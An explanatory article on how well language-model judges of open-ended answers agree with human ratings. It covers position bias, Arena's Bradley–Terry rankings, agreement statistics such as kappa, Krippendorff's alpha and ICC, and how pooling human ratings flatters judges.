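# How well automated judges of open-ended answers match human ratings, compared with multiple-choice tests

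## What are model judges, human ratings and multiple-choice tests?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in reply to text. Researchers have long measured the quality of those replies by giving a model a multiple-choice test and counting how often it picks the correct option, or by asking people to read and rate what it wrote. Since 2023, they have increasingly used a second language model, called a judge, to rate the replies instead. Developers use all three kinds of score to compare and choose models, so it matters how closely the scores agree, and in particular whether a judge's scores can replace human ratings.

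### One question under three methods

If a visiting friend says "It's chilly in here" while the window is open, most listeners would hear a request to do something about it, although the sentence literally describes only the temperature. Linguists call the study of such implied meaning pragmatics, and the three methods can give different results in this area.

A multiple-choice test would put the question like this:

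- (A) The friend wants you to know the temperature.
- (B) The friend wants you to close the window or turn up the heating.
- (C) The friend wants a cold drink.
- (D) The friend is praising the room.

The answer key lists B as correct. A short program compares the model's letter with the key, and the model's multiple-choice accuracy is the share of all questions on which the letters match. Marking costs almost nothing and gives the same result whoever runs it. But the model never has to write a reply, so a correct letter is weak evidence of what it would say in its own words.

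Without answer options, the model has to write its own reply to the question about the friend's remark. One model might write, "They're probably cold and hoping you'll shut the window. You could offer a blanket too." Another might write, "Your friend is observing that the ambient temperature is below a comfortable level." A judge receives the question, one of these answers and grading instructions, such as to score from 1 to 10 how well the answer reflects what the friend meant. It returns a number, often with a sentence or two of explanation. A sensible judge might give the first answer a 9 and the second a 3.

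In human rating, people judge the same material instead of a model. Three raters might give the blanket answer 9, 8 and 6. Researchers often average the scores for each answer, here about 7.7, and compare the model judge's score with that average. Alternatively, they show people both answers and ask which is better, which gives a preference rather than a score.

Human ratings depend a good deal on what the raters were shown and asked. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries that many researchers have used to test model judges. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked their judges for scores on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, often one summary at a time, and in one case didn't define fluency for the judge. Some of the disagreement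 between judges and people in such comparisons may come from these differences in how they were asked to rate.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the two main formats for model judges. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer on its own. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

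Single-answer grading scales well because each answer needs only one verdict, while the number of pairs to compare grows much faster, from 45 with ten models to 1,225 with fifty. But a judge scoring answers separately may give two decent ones the same 8 and miss a difference that a direct comparison would reveal. Absolute scores also tend to shift more than comparisons do when researchers change the judge model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which judges matched people more closely when comparing answers than when scoring them. It also lists comparison prompts that force a choice, others that allow a tie, and others that separate "both good" from "both bad". In the chilly room example, this last format would distinguish two tactful replies from two obtuse ones.

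When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, though some of those pairs would have been hard for a person to judge too. Their remedy, still in use, is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

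Either format can include a reference answer, written or approved by people, which the judge sees alongside the answer it is grading. References help most where there is a definite right answer. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in only 3 of 20. GPT-4 had produced these reference solutions itself by solving the problems separately beforehand, so it could already do much of the maths, and seeing the wrong working had caused it to misjudge the answers.

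A reference answer is harder to use in the chilly room example. "They would like you to close the window" would help a judge reject the reply about ambient temperature. But a judge that followed it closely might also mark down "Do you want to borrow a jumper?", which is just as good a response.

### Why judges spread after 2023

Older automatic methods had already run into this difficulty. Programs such as BLEU and ROUGE, built for translations and summaries, score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference, so they would find no match between "Shut the window" and "they'd like it warmer". Most open-ended questions have no single correct wording, and many have no reference answer at all, so human raters were the only credible option.

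Human raters are slow and expensive. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students compare pairs of chatbot answers and check their facts, which took three to five minutes a pair. At that pace, 3,000 comparisons, about the number of expert votes Zheng and colleagues collected in 2023, would take 150 to 250 hours. By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gathered about 541,000 verdicts from 21 model judges within five weeks. Zheng and colleagues had also reported that GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, which gave researchers a reason to accept the cheaper method.

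Even Arena, the company that grew out of the Chatbot Arena voting site, now uses automated verdicts until human votes come in. Its AutoEval system, launched on 30 July 2026, is a scoring model trained on millions of past human votes. Arena reports that AutoEval can place a new model in the rankings in under an hour, while human votes take days.

### Consistent and wrong

Model judges can be assessed for reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures the quality it is meant to capture. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error, which scatters results from one run to the next, harms reliability, while systematic error, which pushes results in one direction, harms validity.

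Norman and colleagues describe a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, the simplest case of a measure that is reliable but not valid. If the blanket answer comes before the ambient-temperature answer, the judge picks the blanket answer every time. If the two are swapped, it picks the ambient-temperature answer every time. The judge is perfectly reliable, but its verdicts have nothing to do with what the friend meant.

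Milder versions exist in practice. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeating their own verdicts. Yet Qwen chose the answer in one slot about 69% of the time, and Gemini about 62%, while an unbiased judge would choose each slot 50% of the time. The best judges in the same test were within half a percentage point of 50%.

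Swapping the order exposes that fault, but a judge can also be consistently wrong about content. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score each answer three times and compared the results with the average of nine human raters. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score each time on 97.3% of items, but its correlation with the human average was 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

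Model judges can agree with one another without matching human ratings. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of answers about human-rights cases, three judges agreed on how comprehensive the answers were far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale that corrects for chance). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The correlations are probably weak partly because the three humans barely agreed, which makes their average an unreliable standard.

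Researchers usually check a judge's validity by comparing it with human ratings, which is a good check only if the ratings are sound. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple predictors using only the surface form of answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set from the 2023 study. A judge could therefore agree with people on about two thirds of those votes without using the meaning of the answers. Agreement with people is evidence of validity, but a high rate needs to be compared with the rate such predictors achieve.

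### How votes become a ranking

The verdicts described so far concern single answers, but most people who consult an evaluation want to know which model is better overall. The best-known source for that is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets replies from two unnamed models. They vote for one, or press "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learn the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale. Two people might give the same reply a 7 and a 9, but both can say which of two replies they prefer.

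The site had about 240,000 votes in January 2024 and, by Arena's count, more than 82 million in June 2026. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the table, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Anyone who visits the site can vote, and Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. "Human preference" on this site therefore means what these visitors prefer on the questions they chose to ask.

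To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every language model one number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For models *i* and *j* with strengths *s*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

If two models have equal strengths, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the votes people cast most probable, and the ranking lists the models from strongest to weakest. Only differences in strength affect the chances of winning, so the analyst can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others from there.

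This lets Arena compare models that have never been paired directly. If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z 73% of the time, X's strength is 2 higher than Z's, and X should beat Z 88% of the time. However, a single strength doesn't show how a model's performance varies by task. A model that writes good condolence letters and poor code gets a strength somewhere in between, depending on what visitors happened to ask.

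### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

The formula can also rank models using a judge's verdicts instead of human votes, and we can then compare the two rankings. A judge can therefore match people in two ways. Item-level agreement is how often the judge sides with the person who voted on a single answer or pair. System-level correlation is how closely the judge's ranking of whole models matches the human ranking. Reports on judges often quote one figure as though it measured both.

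Two judges can agree with people equally often and still rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 60 of 100 comparisons, and each judge agrees with them on 65. If the first judge's 35 disagreements fall at random, it reverses about 21 of X's wins and 14 of Y's, which leaves X ahead with 53 wins. At that rate, X's lead would be clear over a few thousand comparisons. If the second judge's 35 disagreements all go against X, because it marks down X's short replies, X is left with 25 wins and Y ranks first.

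Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same 4,000 Arena contests among nine models, re-judged by five current judges. Every judge had low item-level agreement as measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Item level (kappa) | System level (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
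| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Flash-Lite often disagreed with the individual voter, but it ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the human ranking, while Luna ordered 15 differently. Kappa is low partly because each contest has only one person's vote, so a careless or eccentric vote counts against any judge that chooses correctly. That noise mostly averages out over a whole ranking. With only nine models, the gap between 0.89 and 0.67 is a difference of four pairs, so the order of the judges in the middle of the table is not very reliable.

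Collecting more verdicts from a model judge makes its overall result more reliable only when its errors are random. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models between which human voters had a clear favourite. Flash-Lite reliably identified the favourite in 22 of them with 25 verdicts per pair. On some pairs, human voters needed more than 25 votes. Opus 5.5 did not reliably identify the favourite in eight of the 23 pairs at any sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

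## How is agreement between a judge and people measured?

The simplest measure of item-level agreement is raw agreement, which Gu and colleagues define as the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items. A judge that matches the human on 80 of 100 answers scores 80%. Whether 80% is good depends partly on how often the two would have matched by chance. Some statistics correct for chance, and others give credit for near misses on a numerical scale. The same judge can score well on one of these statistics and poorly on another.

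### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, suits verdicts that fall into categories, such as "good" and "bad". It compares raw agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected if both raters kept using each label as often as they do now but assigned the labels at random, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a judge and a human each label the same 100 answers good or bad, and they agree on 80. If each calls half the answers good, they would both say "good" by chance on 25% of answers and both say "bad" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

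If the judge and the human both call 85% of the answers good, chance agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, although raw agreement is still 80%. Out of 100 answers, they agree on 75 good ones and only 5 bad ones, so the judge missed 10 of the 15 that the human called bad. A judge that called every answer good would have higher raw agreement, at 85%, but a kappa of 0.

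Lopsided labels like these are common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a set of annotations and agreed with one another on 92.6% of them. Their kappa was only 0.067, because they had marked nearly all the annotations as correct. The paper also gives an adjusted kappa, PABAK, of 0.853. With two labels, PABAK assumes that chance agreement is 50% however often the raters use each label, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus one and adds no information.

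*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for the same reason and instead reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1. AC1 assumes less chance agreement as the labels become more lopsided. In the example where both raters call 85% of answers good, kappa is 0.22, PABAK is 0.60 and AC1 is 0.73. Kappa is the most informative of the three for someone who wants the judge to catch bad answers, but the plain count of 5 caught out of 15 is more informative than kappa.

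Kappa is also uninformative when the correct label never varies, because chance agreement then equals raw agreement and every judge gets exactly 0. Norman and colleagues point out that this happens with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, because its standard loading program always puts the better answer first. When they randomised the order, the same judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

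The words that papers often attach to kappa values are only conventions. On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. On McHugh's stricter scale, from *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate" and 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak". It is more useful to compare a judge's agreement with people to how well people agree with one another on the same items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa with the kappas for all ten pairs of its five human annotators.

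### Near misses and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. If a human gives an answer 5 out of 5, a judge that gives it 4 is as wrong as one that gives it 1. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving each disagreement a weight, usually the square of the distance between the two scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the human scored *i* and the judge scored *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between 4 and 5 has a weight of 1, and a disagreement between 1 and 5 has a weight of 16. This weighting suits ratings on a short scale with a clear order.

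Both kinds of kappa compare two raters who scored the same items. In many rating projects, thirty people might each score a different handful of answers, with three ratings per answer. Krippendorff's alpha covers that case. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains, it applies wherever two or more observers, judges or instruments describe the same set of things. The formula compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement:

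$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked from the whole collection, regardless of item. The disagreement between two categories is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and the disagreement between two scores is usually their squared difference. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

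### The same order with different scores

Many papers report a correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation applied to ranks, so only the order of the items matters. Kendall's is the share of all pairs of items that the judge and humans put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 0.89 that Han and Kim reported for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a Kendall correlation. Of 36 pairs of models, 34 were in the human order and 2 were reversed, which gives (34 − 2) / 36, or 0.89.

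Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, so the two aren't interchangeable. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared automatic scores for 72 research reports with expert assessments and found Kendall correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 and Spearman correlations of 0.78 to 0.83. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are equal when there are only two labels, so reporting all three then provides no more evidence than reporting one.

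A high correlation doesn't mean the scores are close. Suppose a human scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, and the judge always adds one point. The order is identical and every correlation is 1, but the judge never gives the same score as the human.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can detect such an offset. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variation of interest divided by the total variation. For ratings, the variation of interest is the real difference between items, and the unwanted part comes from raters who score higher or lower than others and from random noise:

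$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

A second version, the consistency ICC, leaves out the rater term, so a constant offset between raters does not lower it. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when raters are biased, because a consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC shows the bias. The table below gives several statistics for the judge that adds one point. In the last column, the answers are closer in quality.

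| Statistic | Human scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Human scores 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The judge makes the same one-point error in both columns. Its agreement ICC falls from 0.83 to 0.50 only because the answers differ less from one another, so a one-point error is larger relative to those differences. This makes agreement figures from different sets of answers hard to compare, even when the judge and the statistic are the same.

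An offset does no harm in ranking models if the judge adds the same amount to every model's scores, but it matters if an answer needs a 7 to pass. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. They also tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers that three experts had scored. Thirty-six of the models reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in or above the range found among the experts. That range is rough because three experts form only three pairs.

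Reporting both kinds of statistic can also rule out an offset as the explanation for poor agreement. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public-sector uses, three judges scored how far irrelevant material had misled a model and reached an alpha of only 0.42. Their rank correlation was about as low, so the judges ranked the answers differently, and shifting one judge's scores up or down wouldn't have fixed the disagreement.

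### Ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts

All these formulas assume that each rater gave a usable verdict on every item. But a judge may declare a tie, report that it can't assess an answer, refuse, or return text from which the scoring program can't extract a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that researchers sometimes drop such items and sometimes count them as one of the ordinary labels, but almost never present this as a deliberate choice.

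The choice changes the result. In an example from the same survey, a judge and a human each decide whether the same 100 answers meet a requirement. Each replies "cannot assess" on 20 answers, and 10 of these are the same, so 30 answers lack a firm verdict from at least one of them.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
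| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

Leaving out items marked "cannot assess" shows how well the judge agrees with people when both give a firm verdict. Keeping "cannot assess" as a third label also tests whether the judge abstains when it should. Counting it as "not met" makes a cautious judge look the same as a harsh one. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend stating which method was used and reporting the share of items without a firm verdict alongside the agreement figure. Otherwise, a judge could improve its score by abstaining on hard cases.

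Unreadable verdicts can affect measured agreement more than the choice of statistic does. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short answers against lists of ten claims, and 30 of its replies could not be parsed into ten clear verdicts. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the readable cases. Accuracy over all 210 answers was 85.2% if an unreadable reply counted as failing the answer, and 79.5% if it counted as a wrong decision by the judge. The unreadable replies were unevenly spread, and two of the fifteen questions had no readable replies.

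Ties raise the same problem in pairwise comparisons. Norman and colleagues reported a gap of 33 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa across 21 judges on MT-Bench. Their raw agreement excluded pairs that people had called ties, but their kappa included them, so part of the gap comes from how they handled ties rather than from correcting for chance.

Researchers can also remove the middle verdict by merging it with another. In *DRBench Pro*, the judge and the human reviewers chose from three verdicts, and the researchers counted "satisfied" as 1 and the other two as 0 before measuring agreement. The judge therefore counted as agreeing with the reviewers even when it chose one of the lower verdicts and they chose the other.

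Even when a judge writes a readable score, a researcher can either use that number or average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, the written score is probably 8 and the average is 8.4. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which presents a method for combining judges, reports a mean Spearman correlation of 0.26 from written scores alone and 0.31 from averaged scores alone. It recommends that papers state the scale's range and how they extracted the score.

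### Does the grading scale matter?

Researchers have usually chosen a rating scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, by habit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the three scales in random order, with the items shuffled each time. Students and models could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the shorter scales weren't necessarily coarser.

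Each of six existing benchmarks supplied the same number of items. For each scale, the researchers averaged every item's twelve human scores and, separately, its six model scores, then calculated the agreement ICC between the two sets of averages.

| Benchmark | What raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| MoralChoice | Choices in moral dilemmas | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
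| ToxiGen | Toxicity of statements | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers to questions that invite common errors | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended chatbot answers | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| All 150 items | | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that a scale's range changes how good an answer must be for raters to give it a certain fraction of the maximum score, but they did not test this explanation separately. Their results do show that a model's scores on one scale are not simply a rescaled version of its scores on another. When the same model scored the same items on all three scales and its scores were converted to a common range, the average ICC was 0.96 on MoralChoice but 0.74 on MT-Bench.

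The human ratings also changed with the scale. Between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, agreement with the models fell from 0.84 to 0.75 for the six men and from 0.83 to 0.81 for the six women. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10, while agreement among the models barely changed. Much of the 0–10 scale's poor result may therefore come from how these six men used it. Overall agreement was only 0.013 higher on 0–5 than on 0–100, and each benchmark supplied just 25 items. These results are a reason to avoid comparing scores across scales, but they only weakly support using 0–5 as a general rule.

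Agreement varies much more between benchmarks than between scales. The overall ICC is 0.85, but it is near 0.5 for summaries and chatbot answers, the kinds of free-form text that judges most often score. Pooling the benchmarks raises the overall figure because they differ so much from one another, just as widely spaced answers raised the figure for the judge that adds one point.

On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between human and model scores was 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on STS-B. Although the models were slightly closer to people on MT-Bench, the ICC there was 0.52, compared with 0.91 on STS-B. An ICC is low when raters disagree about which items are better, which can happen even when all their scores are close together.

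### Reliability figures that describe the questions

Some researchers assess judges with statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats each score as a true score plus error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between the people tested. Several of its statistics need only one round of scoring and no correct labels, so they appeal to researchers who lack human ratings. Zhu's paper shows that three of them can give very little information about the judge.

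Zhu wrote the 210 answers so that the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Each answer to a science question contained some of the ten claims on its checklist, and often a similar but different sentence in place of a missing claim. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge was wrong about 4.72% of the claims.

One of the three statistics is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how far the yes-or-no items in a test rise and fall together:

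$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

*K* is the number of claims on the checklist, $p_j$ is the share of answers marked as containing claim *j*, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so the 0.522 is not evidence that this judge was mediocre.

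The near match is partly luck, because the judge's errors bunched together and raised the coefficient. Random errors at the same rates would have given about 0.47. The formula also has no term for the judge, so it can't separate the judge's mistakes from the mix of answers. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality.

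The other two statistics are easily mistaken for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. At pass marks from four to seven claims, the judge's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. The dependability index, which compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with the size of the errors, was 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge and 0.54 to 0.68 for the perfect verdicts. The Livingston–Lewis method gave even the perfect verdicts an "accuracy" of only 0.75 to 0.85, because it estimates whether an answer's result reflects how the answer would do on the wider set of claims that the checklist samples. That estimate makes sense for an exam, but it doesn't show whether the judge applied this checklist correctly.

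Zhu tested one judge on artificial answers, so the error rate may not carry over to ordinary text. The main argument doesn't depend on that rate, because researchers can't estimate the judge's own contribution without varying the judge or the prompt. Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on correct labels, where they exist, to see what a perfect judge would score. Researchers without correct labels can reword the judge's instructions several times and measure how much the verdicts change, though this tests only consistency.

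When the labels are correct, the simplest and most useful figures are how often the judge wrongly accepts a claim and how often it wrongly rejects one. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Kappa and the correlations don't show the direction of the error, because they are the same for a judge that is too strict and one that is too lenient by the same amount.

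## Whose ratings should a judge match when people disagree?

When researchers check a judge against people, they usually combine several people's ratings of each answer into a pooled label by taking the average, the median or the majority choice. Suppose three people rate one answer 6, 6 and 6 out of 10, and another 2, 6 and 10. Both answers have an average and a median of 6. A judge that gives both answers a 6 matches both pooled labels, but it agrees with only one of the three people on the second answer.

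Disagreement of this kind is common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five chose the same label on only about a quarter of turns. A judge's agreement with the most popular label was 0.34 on turns where that label got only two of the five votes, and 0.38 where it got three or four.

### Why the usual comparison flatters the judge

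Researchers often report a judge's agreement with the pooled label next to the average agreement between pairs of people. If the two figures are similar, they conclude that the judge is about as good as a person. But averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual quirks and slips, which makes a pooled label easier to match than one person's rating. If all raters' scores vary by the same amount, the judge's correlation with the average of *k* people is:

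$$r_{\text{judge, average}} = r_{\text{judge, person}} \sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\, r_{\text{person, person}}}}$$

If a judge correlates at 0.5 with each person, and people also correlate at 0.5 with one another, the judge is as good as one more person. Yet its correlation rises to 0.61 with the average of three people and 0.65 with the average of six.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this effect on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people and five model judges scored how well each answer met the requirements of its task. The judges' average correlation with individual people was 0.418, lower than the people's correlation with one another, which was 0.474. The judges' correlation with the average of all three people was 0.519, which seemed to put them ahead of the humans. The formula also gives 0.519, so averaging accounts for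 all of the apparent lead. When the researchers compared one person and the judges with the average of the other two people, the person's correlation was higher, at about 0.55 against 0.49 for the judges.

The mismatch also appears in papers mainly about other subjects. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports a kappa of 0.82 between its validity judge and labels pooled from five experts, and kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. The judge's kappa only matches the lowest between experts, even though pooled labels are easier to match than one expert's. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring the judge's agreement with individual raters. Six people labelled whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule, with two people labelling each response. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual people, and 0.76 between people.

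Some researchers treat it as settled that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of human agreement in subjective areas. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier studies. A study can support that conclusion only if it gives the judge and the people the same target.

### A reanalysis of three sets of ratings

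*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) rechecked three sets of human ratings from software engineering. Three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries of what a piece of code does, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why), and nine students had rated the readability of 124 code snippets. For each set, the paper used the scores of the automated judge that had done best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

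They first sorted the commit messages into high consensus (all six raters gave the same score), partial consensus (scores spanned one point) and low consensus (scores spanned two or more points). When raters scored how well a message described *what* had changed, only 8.5% of messages had high consensus and 45% had low consensus. The raters' overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 does not show how common such disagreement was.

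The researchers next calculated a human baseline that matches the judge's task. They held out one rater, took the median of the others' ratings, and checked how closely the held-out rater matched it. They repeated this for every rater and calculated a single alpha from all the results. The table compares this baseline, the judge's agreement with the pooled label, and the usual human–human agreement.

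| What people rated | Judge with pooled label | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Summary adequacy, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
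| Commit message: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge falls below the held-out person in all nine rows, by 0.03 to 0.30, although it beats the usual human–human figure in the last two. The correction is small for the summaries because they had only three raters, so the held-out person is compared with the median of just two. He and colleagues also compared the judge with each rater individually. People again agreed more with one another than with the judge in every row, although the readability difference could be due to chance.

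Judges look most impressive on disputed items, but the way those items are selected can exaggerate their advantage over people. On the 68 Python summaries whose adequacy divided the raters most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.41, while the held-out rater's was −0.02. The researchers had put those summaries in the low-agreement group because the raters disagreed, which pushes human agreement down. The judge's scores played no part in the selection, so it didn't lower the judge's alpha in the same way.

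To see how much this explained, He and colleagues had one of the three human raters act as the judge. The other two determined which summaries counted as disputed and also supplied the labels. The rater acting as judge exceeded the human baseline by 0.39 on Python summaries and 0.48 on Java ones. On the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo exceeded it by only 0.30 and 0.26. GPT-4-turbo's lead on disputed summaries is therefore no evidence that it judges them better than a person would.

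Each commit message had six raters, so the researchers could use three to identify the disputed messages and the other three to assess the judge. On disputed messages, GPT-4 had seemed to lead people by 0.24 in rating how well a message explained *why* the code changed. Using the held-out baseline reduced the lead to 0.06, and splitting the raters reduced it to 0.03, which is close to zero. The lead was 0.07 when they compared GPT-4 with individual raters, but that comparison doesn't correct for how they selected the messages. GPT-4 may be about as good as one more person at this task.

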